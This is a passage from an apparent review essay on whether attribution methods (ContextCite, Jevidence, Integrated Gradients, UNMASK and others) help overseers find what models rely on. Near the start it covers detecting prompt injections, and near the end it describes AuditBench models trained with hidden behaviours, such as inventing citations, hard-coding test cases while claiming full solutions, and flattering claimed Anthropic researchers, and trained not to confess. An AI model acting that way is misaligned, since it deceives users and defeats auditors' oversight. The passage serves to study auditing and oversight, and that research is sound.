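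Cohen-Wang and colleagues check the scores with two deletion tests. One works like comprehensiveness but measures how much the log-probability of the response falls. The other, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), removes random sets of sentences and checks whether the scores predict which removals lower that log-probability most. ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients and leave-one-out on both tests.

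ContextCite was also good at finding prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a document to take over the model's response. It ranked the injected text first in more than 95% of cases. Someone marking evidence for the answer to the user's question would have no reason to mark an instruction to ignore the question.

In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the two relations together. They showed Llama 3 8B only the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. This check predicted whether the answer was correct much better than asking the same question with the whole context. If the sentences that caused an answer don't support it, the answer is probably wrong.

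### A probe that beats its own training targets

*Jevidence*, from November 2026, shows how much the two kinds of attribution can differ. It concerns System One models, which are classifiers made from language models. They read a document, a question and a list of possible answers, then give each answer a probability without writing any text. The team wanted to show users the relevant evidence without slowing these models down. The paper states that it aims to find information relevant to the question rather than information that influenced the prediction.

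The training targets, however, are measures of influence. The team split each document into units, such as sentences and table rows, and computed leave-one-out scores for 44,747 training questions. They then trained a linear probe, which is just a weighted sum, to predict those scores from the model's attention:

sⱼ = θ · bⱼ

The vector bⱼ records how much attention each chosen attention head gives unit j, both from the last token of the prompt and on average from a few tokens before it. Training uses no human marks and picks the weights θ that make the scores s correlate as closely as possible with the leave-one-out scores for the same question. The trained probe reads attention that the model has already computed, so it adds 2 to 7% to the running time. On the Gemma models, leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long.

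The team then tested the probe against human-marked evidence on 3,279 questions from seven datasets covering contracts, financial reports, scientific claims, government guidance and other subjects. The main measure, Hit@1, is the percentage of questions for which the top-ranked unit is one that people marked. The table gives results for two ordinary language models and for versions of them, named Jeff, that the team had fine-tuned for decisions.

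| Method | Gemma-4-31B | Jeff-1.1-Large (from Gemma) | Qwen3.6-27B | Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jevidence | 88.9 | 90.3 | 77.9 | 85.1 |
| ContextCite, 128 runs | 79.2 | 86.4 | 81.2 | 87.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 62.9 | 78.4 | 73.2 | 80.4 |
| BM25 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Random order | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Jevidence beat leave-one-out on 20 of the 24 models in a wider comparison. It is less dependable on Qwen models, where ContextCite sometimes did better and the probe could be sensitive to its settings. With Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B, its score on the financial questions was 69.3 when it read the eight tokens before the last one and 93.5 when it read seven.

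A probe can beat the scores it was trained on. It has only one set of weights for all 44,747 questions, so it can't reproduce what happened in each document. Instead, it presumably learns how the model's attention looks when a passage matters, then detects the same pattern in documents where removing the passage would change nothing.

### Where the improvement comes from

The Jevidence team tested this by sorting questions by the effect of deleting the marked evidence. They counted a deletion as having an effect if it lowered the probability of the model's answer by at least 0.05. Where deleting a single marked unit had an effect, Jevidence led leave-one-out by only 1.2 points on Jeff-1.1-Large and 4.6 on Gemma-4-31B. On the other questions, it led by 20 to 30 points on Jeff-1.1-Large and 34 to 42 on Gemma-4-31B.

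Some of those large gains would be useful to an overseer too. On some questions, only deleting all the marked units together had an effect. On others, unmarked parts of the document contained the same evidence. Leave-one-out misses evidence that appears twice, just as it missed "superb" when "brilliant" was also in the review. The model used the document in these cases, and the probe often found a relevant part that leave-one-out missed.

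According to *Jevidence*, the model could answer most of the remaining questions without the document. If so, a low leave-one-out score for the marked sentence is correct, because the sentence made no difference to the answer. The benchmark still counts that score as a miss and rewards the probe for ranking the sentence first.

More worryingly, the team's rules can also group a question with those that don't need the document when the model must have relied on text in it that nobody marked. This happens when deleting the marked evidence has no effect and the marked evidence alone doesn't preserve the answer, but deleting the whole document would change it. An overseer would want to see the unmarked text, but a method that found it would score lower than one that returned the expected evidence.

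BM25 is a search formula that ranks units by the words they share with the question, so it gives the same ranking whatever the model does. It scored 78.2% on AUROC, the probability that a random marked unit outranks a random unmarked one. This was higher than the score for leave-one-out on seven of the eight models in the main comparison. A method can therefore score well on this benchmark without using any information about the model.

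### Right evidence for a wrong answer

Jevidence often finds the marked evidence even when the model answers incorrectly. For Gemma-4-12B, the probe ranked a marked unit first in 85.1% of the 578 questions the model got wrong and 89.9% of those it got right. The gap was larger for Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B, at 68.9% for wrong answers and 86.1% for right ones. The team suggests using the evidence to check a model's decisions and help correct them.

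One financial question asks for United Parcel Service's total return over the five years to the end of 2012. A table in the company's report shows what $100 invested at the start would have become: $121.46 in UPS, $108.59 in the S&P 500 and $127.07 in the Dow Jones transportation average. The annotators marked the UPS row, which gives a return of 21.46%. A model might instead answer 27.07% because it used the Dow Jones row.

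A reader checking the answer needs to see the UPS row, which makes the error obvious, but an overseer investigating the error needs the Dow Jones row. If the attribution method highlights the UPS row and the overseer takes this as an explanation of the model's behavior, they would naturally conclude that the model found the right row and got the arithmetic wrong. The developer might then spend weeks working on arithmetic when the fault is in how the model reads tables. Yet scoring against human marks would count the UPS row as correct and the Dow Jones row as incorrect.

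In a further experiment, the *Jevidence* team turned 550 of the financial questions into yes-or-no questions about a proposed answer. The proposed answer was the true value, a wrong value calculated from a neighbouring number, or the letter x. Jevidence ranked the evidence almost equally well in all three cases, while leave-one-out did much worse with the wrong value and the letter, in some cases by 60% or more. The team treats this as a difference in robustness.

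But a model can reject "x" as a percentage return without looking at the table. Deleting the UPS row should then have no effect, and the row's low leave-one-out score is correct. The wrong value is a harder case. A model might reject 27.07% because it read the UPS row, and reject it again after the row is deleted because nothing in the report supports it. The answer is "no" both times, so leave-one-out can't show whether the model used the row.

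### Passages the model did not need

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, study the case where the model learned the answer in training. In their example, a question about the software library pandas comes with a passage that correctly states that a certain command works in version 1. If the model has already learned this, removing the passage barely changes its answer, so the passage gets a score near zero. Trinh and colleagues consider that a failure, because a system that discarded low-scoring passages would lose evidence that a reader needs to verify the answer.

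They judge a passage's importance by whether it helps the model answer correctly, so they measure accuracy A with no context, with the full context, with only the k top-ranked passages, and with those passages removed.

gain = A(full) − A(none)

sufficiency = (A(top k only) − A(none)) / gain

necessity = (A(full) − A(top k removed)) / gain

Higher scores are better for both sufficiency and necessity, unlike ERASER's version of sufficiency. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time with no context, 80% with the full context, 70% with only the top passages and 60% with those passages removed. The full context adds 40 points, so sufficiency is (70 − 40)/40 = 0.75 and necessity is (80 − 60)/40 = 0.5. Trinh and colleagues combine the two by taking the square root of their product, which is 0.61 here. If sufficiency is high and necessity is low, the top passages are enough to get the answer, but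 other passages contain the same information.

To control what a model knows, researchers fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. Each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions came with six passages, three from that collection and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. The researchers ranked the passages with four attribution methods, including ContextCite, before and after fine-tuning. They then compared the rankings using a score that gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 when the rankings fully agree. The scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56.

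TracLLM, which searches long contexts by removing passages, had the best combined score in seven of nine settings, but its rankings were among the least stable. ContextCite had the highest LDS on every dataset. Trinh and colleagues take such differences as evidence that probability-based tests miss something. They may be right, but they ran those tests on different datasets from the other tests, so some of the difference could come from the questions used.

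The combined scores may also be noisy. For Llama 3 8B, every sufficiency and necessity score for three of the four methods is a multiple of one eighth, after rounding. This suggests that the context improved accuracy very little, in which case a few questions could change the scores a lot.

They also tried to use the attribution scores to tell which passages came from the fine-tuning documents, treating a low score as a sign that the model already knew the material. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any context, so the model may have needed none of the six passages. In that case, even a perfect measure of reliance would score all six near zero and couldn't separate them. The result shows that the scores are a poor guide to where the model's knowledge came from, but it is weak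 evidence that they misrepresent what the model relied on.

### Whether the low score is an error

Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should rank the passages the same way before and after fine-tuning, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it. This requirement is wrong for an overseer, because fine-tuning changes the model. If the new model no longer depends on a passage, an unchanged score would describe the old model. Trinh and colleagues count changes in ranking after fine-tuning against ContextCite, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues had asked for this behaviour.

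The low score could mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its contents, so an overseer who reads it as a lack of support for the answer could be badly wrong. Running the model with no context helps distinguish the two cases. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the document.

Even then, the model may have used the passage. Memory and the passage could each be enough to produce the answer, and deletion removes only the passage. A better test is to edit the passage so that it contradicts what the model remembers. For example, the passage about pandas could be changed to say that the command doesn't work in version 1. If the model's answer changes to match, the model relies on the passage, even though deleting it had no effect. If the answer stays the same, the case for a score near zero is much stronger.

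*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) uses a labelling rule that could help here. It runs a vision-language model with two inputs together, then with each one alone. The label is "either" if either input alone reproduces the joint answer, and "both" if neither does. For the pandas passage and the model's memory, the label "either" would be more informative than a high or low score.

Using correct answers as the reference creates another problem for oversight. An injected instruction that makes the model answer wrongly counts as unimportant because it doesn't help the model answer correctly, even though it is the first thing an overseer should see.

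### Five choices behind a score

Nguyen argues that an attribution score for a generative model has no fixed meaning until someone states the question it answers. The Attribution Contract, from May 2026, lists five choices that define this question. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and someone wants to explain the word "noir".

| Choice | One way to fill it in |
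|---|---|
| Score: which number to explain | the log-probability of "noir" |
| Conditioning: what to hold fixed | the words "Le chien est" |
| Output: what to explain | the word "noir" |
| Process: how the model generates text | one token at a time, left to right |
| Eligible features: what can receive credit | the words of the prompt |

With these choices, most of the credit goes to "black". If "Le chien est" can also receive credit, most of it goes there, because those words help to predict that an adjective such as "noir" comes next. Both results are correct. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from the credit on "Le chien est" that the prompt hardly mattered.

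The same mistake could mislead a developer debugging a summary that contains an invented fact. If the highest scores fall on the words the model had just written, the developer may conclude that the source document didn't contribute to the error. To find out whether a passage in the document led to the error, the developer has to hold the model's earlier words fixed and assign scores only to the document.

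Nguyen measured how much this matters by applying Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, on 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens the other 36%. Nguyen then held the model's earlier tokens fixed and compared the two rankings of the prompt tokens. Their rank correlation was only 0.63, and their top-five lists shared just over half of their tokens on average.

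Choices that look like technical details had a similar effect. Explaining a token's probability and explaining the logarithm of that probability gave rankings of the prompt tokens with a correlation of only 0.47, even though the two quantities always put candidate tokens in the same order.

Some of this reordering may be numerical error. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The router can choose different sub-networks at each step along the path that Integrated Gradients follows. Even with 200 steps, the sum of the scores differed from the correct total by a median of 47%. Holding the router's choices fixed reduced this error to 17%. The answers were also at most 16 tokens long, so the 29% share may not hold for long responses. The general point doesn't depend on these figures, since the translation example has two correct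 answers.

### How two sound benchmarks can disagree

Two tests that follow Nguyen's rule of re-scoring the original output can still give different results if they use different definitions of the same output. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* compares a trained attribution system with simple string matching on biographies that Llama 3.1 wrote from lists of facts. Both tests keep or remove the chosen facts. One checks whether the model's new text still implies the original sentence, and the trained system scored higher on it, 0.108 to 0.060. The other measures the probability of the original sentence word for word, and string matching scored higher on that, 0.725 to 0.124. A user who cares about the claim should prefer the first result, and someone trying to explain the exact wording should prefer the second.

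The UPS question shows how much the correct answers can differ. Suppose a generative model answers "27.07%" after reading the Dow Jones row.

| Question | Correct attribution |
|---|---|
| Which row supports the true answer? | the UPS row |
| Which row does the model's answer depend on? | the Dow Jones row |
| Which row supports the model's answer about UPS? | none |
| What best predicted the final "07"? | possibly the "27." that the model had just written |

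A method that returns the UPS row would score higher on a benchmark built on human marks, while one that returns the Dow Jones row would score higher on a deletion benchmark. Each score is valid for what its benchmark measures, but an average of the two would measure neither support for the answer nor its cause.

When a model reads the right row and needs it, the UPS row correctly answers the first three questions in the table. This probably explains why Jevidence and leave-one-out performed almost equally well on questions where a single piece of marked evidence changed the model's answer. A benchmark mostly of such questions would make support and cause look interchangeable, so an overseer could choose a method that fails when the model reads the wrong row.

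## Whether attributions help overseers find unexpected reliance

A high benchmark score means that an attribution method found features the benchmark's builders already knew about. An overseer is looking for a fault that nobody knows about yet, and a good method may not be enough to catch it. If the invented film-review classifier relies on "Netflix", the method may miss the word, or it may rank the word first and the reader may not suspect a fault, since film reviews often mention Netflix. The classifier may also rely on something that isn't a word, such as the review's length or chatty tone. A more accurate method would help only if the original method had missed the word.

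### Models that rely on a tag, a stripe or a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied every step from planting a shortcut to a person's decision. They used three tasks: sorting X-rays of hands into five age groups, grading arthritis in X-rays of knees, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, they added a shortcut to the training images of one class, which was the pre-puberty class for the hand X-rays. The shortcut was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

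The test for reliance added the shortcut to images that the model had put in other classes. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images moved to the marked class. A normal model had to stay below 10% for every class and every shortcut.

They then compared maps from four attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (which discards negative values while passing gradients back through the network). Their visual similarity measure gives 1 for identical images, and they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hand X-rays with the tag.

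| Comparison | Better if | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map and the tag's true position | high | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map and the tag's true position | low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both models' maps, images with the tag | low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Both models' maps, images without the tag | low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

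The top row is roughly what a planted-feature benchmark measures, and the methods look reasonably good there. The second row tests for false alarms, and it shows that a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it. Maps from models that did not use the tag still matched it with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. For plain gradients, the difference between a model that relied on the tag and one that didn't was only 0.09. On the dog photographs the order reversed, with 0.71 for the models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal ones.

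Some of these false alarms may be partly real, because the tag could slightly change a normal model's output without changing the predicted class, and the gradient would reflect that. But an overseer can't tell from the map whether the tag decided the class or only slightly affected the output.

Guided Backprop has the best score in the top row and the worst in the other three. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this type produce nearly the same map even when the later layers of the network change. The maps probably follow edges in the image, and a printed tag has sharp edges. A benchmark that tested only models with the planted shortcut would rank Guided Backprop first.

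The background blur was much harder to find. For the hand X-rays, the similarity between the shortcut models' maps and the blurred area was 0.13 to 0.21, and the best result on any task was 0.35. However, another table in the appendix seems to report the same comparison as 0.49 to 0.92. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the blur result is less certain than the tag result.

### When nobody knows about the tag

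The bottom row of the table simulates an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. If the shortcut model's maps look like a normal model's maps, the engineer has no reason to be suspicious. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail this test for the tag and the stripes.

Their results don't support that reading, because the two models' maps differ for most methods. Across the three tasks with the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on their scale. Only Guided Backprop's maps looked much alike, scoring 0.64 to 0.75.

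The engineer might still not find the tag. Engineers usually don't have a second model without the shortcut to compare with theirs. Even if they did, the image contains no tag to highlight, so the two models' maps would differ somewhere over the bones or the background, and that difference wouldn't suggest the letters "MGH".

The comparison also needs a baseline, because two normal models that start from different random weights will produce somewhat different maps. If their similarity is usually about 0.4, a score of 0.37 is uninformative. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models for each condition, so they could have measured this baseline, but their tables don't include it. Their conclusion is probably right, but this measure is poor evidence for it.

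Their practical advice is easier to defend. To confirm a suspected shortcut with an attribution method, a tester needs an image that contains the shortcut and has to explain the output for the class that the shortcut indicates. This is useful only when someone already suspects the shortcut.

### What 200 people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user has defined with example images. The table gives the median ratings.

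| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who got no warning rated the shortcut models 3 if they saw any of the explanations and 4 if they saw none. So the explanations made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Participants who saw influential training images also rated the normal models 3, so they may have been cautious about all the models.

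The warning told participants what kind of fault to look for, but it did not change the ratings from those who saw SmoothGrad maps, which were supposed to show that fault. They still gave the shortcut models a 3. Only warned participants who saw TCAV scores gave a lower rating of 2. TCAV gives a score to a named concept, which probably leaves less to interpret than a heatmap.

One result suggests caution about small differences here. Among people who got a warning but no explanation, the median was 4 for the shortcut models and 3 for the normal ones, which makes little sense. The participants also varied in expertise. Fifty-one were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject.

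The readers may have done poorly because the maps contained little useful information. On the dog photographs, SmoothGrad's similarity to the tag was 0.76 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 for models that didn't, so even an expert might not have been able to tell the two apart.

### Why the same score can mean opposite things

The impossibility theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues gives one reason why complete and linear methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can fail even before anyone reads the attributions. For example, if a model f has one feature, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness fixes the feature's score at f(1) − f(0), however f behaves between those two points. Here are three invented models whose graphs are straight lines between the points shown.

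| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope just below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A and B have the same score, but slightly reducing the input affects B and not A. C responds most strongly of the three but has a score of zero. Someone who used the scores to decide which models were sensitive to the feature would wrongly clear C and flag A.

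Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a flexible class of models, any behaviour near the input can occur with any attribution score. This is because a model's outputs further from the input can be changed to produce the score without affecting its behaviour near the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

They state the consequence in terms of a rule that reads the score and decides whether to flag a feature. Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of flagging the feature in any model that responds to it. Specificity is its lowest chance of clearing the feature in any model that doesn't. For every such rule,

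specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule guaranteed to catch at least 90% of the real cases therefore can't be guaranteed to clear more than 10% of the harmless ones. Flagging features at random 90% of the time gives the same guarantees.

The theorem applies only when the feature can take a range of values, some of the baseline lies outside the small range in question, and the models are flexible enough to bend in this way. It therefore doesn't cover linear models or features with only two states, such as a word that is either present or deleted. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that plain gradients answer the question correctly for small enough changes.

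Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real data. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution scores identified the features with unusually large effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test was harsh because each feature was a single pixel, and an overseer would normally care about a whole region.

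Instead of using an attribution, overseers can change a feature many times and record the model's output. This works well if they already have a feature in mind, but it helps much less if they don't, because a long document contains too many possible changes to try.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different limit. It finds that, even for very simple functions, scores for individual features can fail when there is just one group of correlated features. It also reports a positive result for scores given to whole groups. Group scores would suit the CV that reveals an applicant's sex through both a first name and a football team, provided that the method puts the two in the same group.

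### A shortcut that is missing from the input

All of this assumes that the shortcut is in the input. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, built a case where it isn't. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. The network learned to use the square to recognise sheep, so it often classified sheep as cows in the test images, which had no squares.

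A Grad-CAM map for one of these mistakes mostly highlighted the sheep. The map couldn't show a red square, because the image didn't contain one. A more faithful method might have highlighted the empty corner, since the missing square helped to cause the mistake. But a reader would have seen a highlighted patch of background, with no way to guess what was missing from it.

Bacha and George therefore look for the explanation in the training data. Their method, training feature attribution, first finds the training images that matter most to a given test image. It compares the directions in which each image would push the network's weights θ:

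S = cos(∇θ L(test), ∇θ L(train))

L is the network's loss on an image, and S is close to 1 when training on one image would also reduce the loss on the other. The method computes the gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels, which gives a map of the pixels that most affect S. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square.

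To check the maps, they kept only the highest-scored pixels of a training image, trained the network on the result for one step and measured the loss on the test image. Over 1,000 pairs of images, keeping the highest-scored 20% of pixels reduced this loss by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% increased it by 0.083, so the maps do find training pixels that matter.

There is much less evidence that these maps reveal a shortcut missing from the image, because the comparison with Grad-CAM uses only one image. In a larger experiment, Bacha and George added a coloured patch to varying shares of the dog images in a training set, and the maps highlighted the patch more as the network came to rely on it. But the test images were ships with the same patch, so an ordinary map could have highlighted it too.

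The method also requires the training data, and someone still has to look at a picture of a sheep with a red square in the corner and realise that the square is the problem. That is easy with a red square, but it would be harder if the problem were a kind of grass that grows only where the sheep were photographed.

### Features that are not a word or a region

The blurred background has a location, so a perfect map would highlight it. But the reader might then conclude that the model had learned to associate a breed with parks or sofas. A map can't show that the model is actually responding to the sharpness of the picture.

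Some methods try to address this by scoring concepts instead of pixels. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes concepts from a network's internal representation of an image and checks whether the prediction changes. It searches for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep the prediction, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it. For some correctly classified pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough. An overseer can immediately understand that result and notice that the concept describes the ship's surroundings rather than the ship.

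Somebody has to write the list of concepts in advance, so the method can't return "blurred background" if it isn't on the list. Adebayo and colleagues found this problem with TCAV, whose scores for the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine did not reveal that the model relied on a tag. They also tried a version that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments. The segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and the approach didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

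### Proposing shortcuts and testing them with edits

An overseer with no suspicions about what a model relies on could ask a language model to suggest some. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system, released in August 2026, that does this without attribution scores to look for shortcuts in text classifiers.

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that might be shortcuts. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for the word "never".
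2. The system runs the code on the training data and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. It checks how the classifier behaves when a pattern is present but the correct label is a different one. If the classifier still favours the associated label, the pattern goes on to the last step.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing their meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.

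For example, "the dog never left the house" could become "the dog stayed in the house all day". The system then measures the change in the probability of the associated label:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

It counts a pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses if the average drop is large enough and statistically significant.

On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the process produced ten candidate patterns. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The patterns included negation and several forms of word overlap between the two sentences, which researchers already knew about from earlier work. The process found these shortcuts without being given them in advance, which is a good sign.

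The last step was especially useful for one pattern, in which "always" or "every" appears in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. This pattern was very strongly associated with its label in the data, with an odds ratio of 10, but neither classifier relied on it. Someone who looked only at the training data would have wrongly reported that the classifiers used it as a shortcut.

On a dataset of toxic comments, six of the ten patterns contained words for demographic groups, such as religions or races. A simpler search for the single words most associated with toxicity returned only insults. The edits confirmed all ten patterns for both classifiers when the system removed overlapping patterns together. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this can exaggerate the effect of each pattern, but the edits still confirmed nine of the ten for BERT when the system removed one at a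 time.

For sentiment, the system tested five word patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDb, and confirmed none of them because none of the edits had a significant effect. The edits have to preserve the meaning, so they presumably replace a word such as "superb" with another word of praise. The prediction then stays the same, even though a sentiment classifier surely uses such words. Ravuru and Srivastava consider confirming none the correct result, because sentiment words are proper evidence.

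The sentiment classifier may still have shortcuts, since classifiers of film reviews can rely on ratings such as "4/10". The system can confirm only patterns that the language model proposed and the statistical filter kept. It can't handle shortcuts that are hard to express as a simple check, such as a topic or a writing style. The edits are also imperfect, though 94 of 100 accepted ones kept the correct label in a check.

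UNMASK still avoids two problems that participants had in Adebayo and colleagues' study. It gives the overseer a description in words instead of a heatmap, and the reliance it describes has already passed a test. The classifiers are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the results don't show how well the approach works on a large language model.

### Whether attribution-guided testing finds more failures

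Attribution scores could also help a tester decide where to look. Chen and Besenk (2026) tested this directly in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*. In metamorphic testing, the tester edits an input in a way that shouldn't change the answer and checks whether it does. For example, a language model might weaken "superb" to "good" in a film review, which should still be positive. Automatic filters then reject edits that change the meaning or read badly.

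The experiments compared editing the word with the highest attribution score against editing a random word. They used four small classifiers and covered film reviews, news topics and software issue reports. The percentages are the share of edits that passed the filters and changed the prediction.

| Type of edit | Word chosen at random | Word chosen by attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Language model weakens or removes the word | 3.91% | 4.63% |
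| Language model inserts a misleading word | 2.67% | 2.76% |

Using attribution uncovered about 18% more failures when edits weakened or removed words, a statistically significant difference, but had no reliable effect when edits inserted words. The abstract gives a much larger figure, 2.30 times as many failures as "heuristic mutation strategies", but this compares edits written by a language model with simpler edits such as deleting a word or adding one at the start. Most of that gain comes from better writing rather than attribution.

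Even the 18% may make attribution look slightly better than it is. The comparison uses the best-performing method, which is a form of leave-one-out, so a test that then weakens or removes the same word largely repeats an experiment whose result the tester already knows.

An overseer would want to see some of these failures. Removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the topic the classifier assigned it, and few people would mark a news agency's name as evidence of a story's topic. Other failures are less clearly faults. Chen and Besenk criticise a classifier for relying on the word "bug" to recognise bug reports, but a person would probably mark that word as evidence too.

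### Audits of language models with planted behaviours

The most realistic test would give an auditor a modern language model with a hidden fault and measure whether attribution helped to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the models for such a test in *AuditBench*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. They used four training set-ups for each behaviour, which gives 56 models.

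The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it also had one of 12 extra tools. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The success rate was 35.5% with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text.

None of the 12 tools in AuditBench scores parts of the prompt, so the benchmark doesn't show whether input attribution would help. Five of the tools examine the network's internals. On average, these five helped with some of the models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but slightly lowered success on those trained most strongly against confession.

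AuditBench shows that auditors often fail to use good evidence. One model wrote code that worked only for the listed test cases and presented it as a full solution. A tool that describes the network's internal activity returned a feature about the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a strong clue. But the auditor went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. In another case, summaries of the target model's conversations described how its enthusiasm grew from one message to the next, and the auditor mistook this for flattery. A benchmark that scored only the tools would have counted both tools' outputs as successes.

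Tools could also do harm. Auditors with those summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as auditors with chat alone, and spent much of that questioning on ideas from the summaries. An attribution map that highlights the wrong words could easily have the same effect.

The planted behaviours also need checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models before using them. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original model did. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, the model may have barely learned the behaviour.

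One of the behaviours suggests where input attribution could and couldn't help. A group of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely found this by chatting with the models, and none of the tools for inspecting the network's internals helped. When the auditor made the target model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Attribution could have confirmed that the mention of Anthropic caused the praise, but only after someone had written a prompt that mentioned Anthropic.

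Another group flattered every user. The auditor could reliably find this by chatting, and attribution seems unlikely to add anything. The flattery comes from training and appears whatever the user writes, so no particular word in the prompt is responsible for it.
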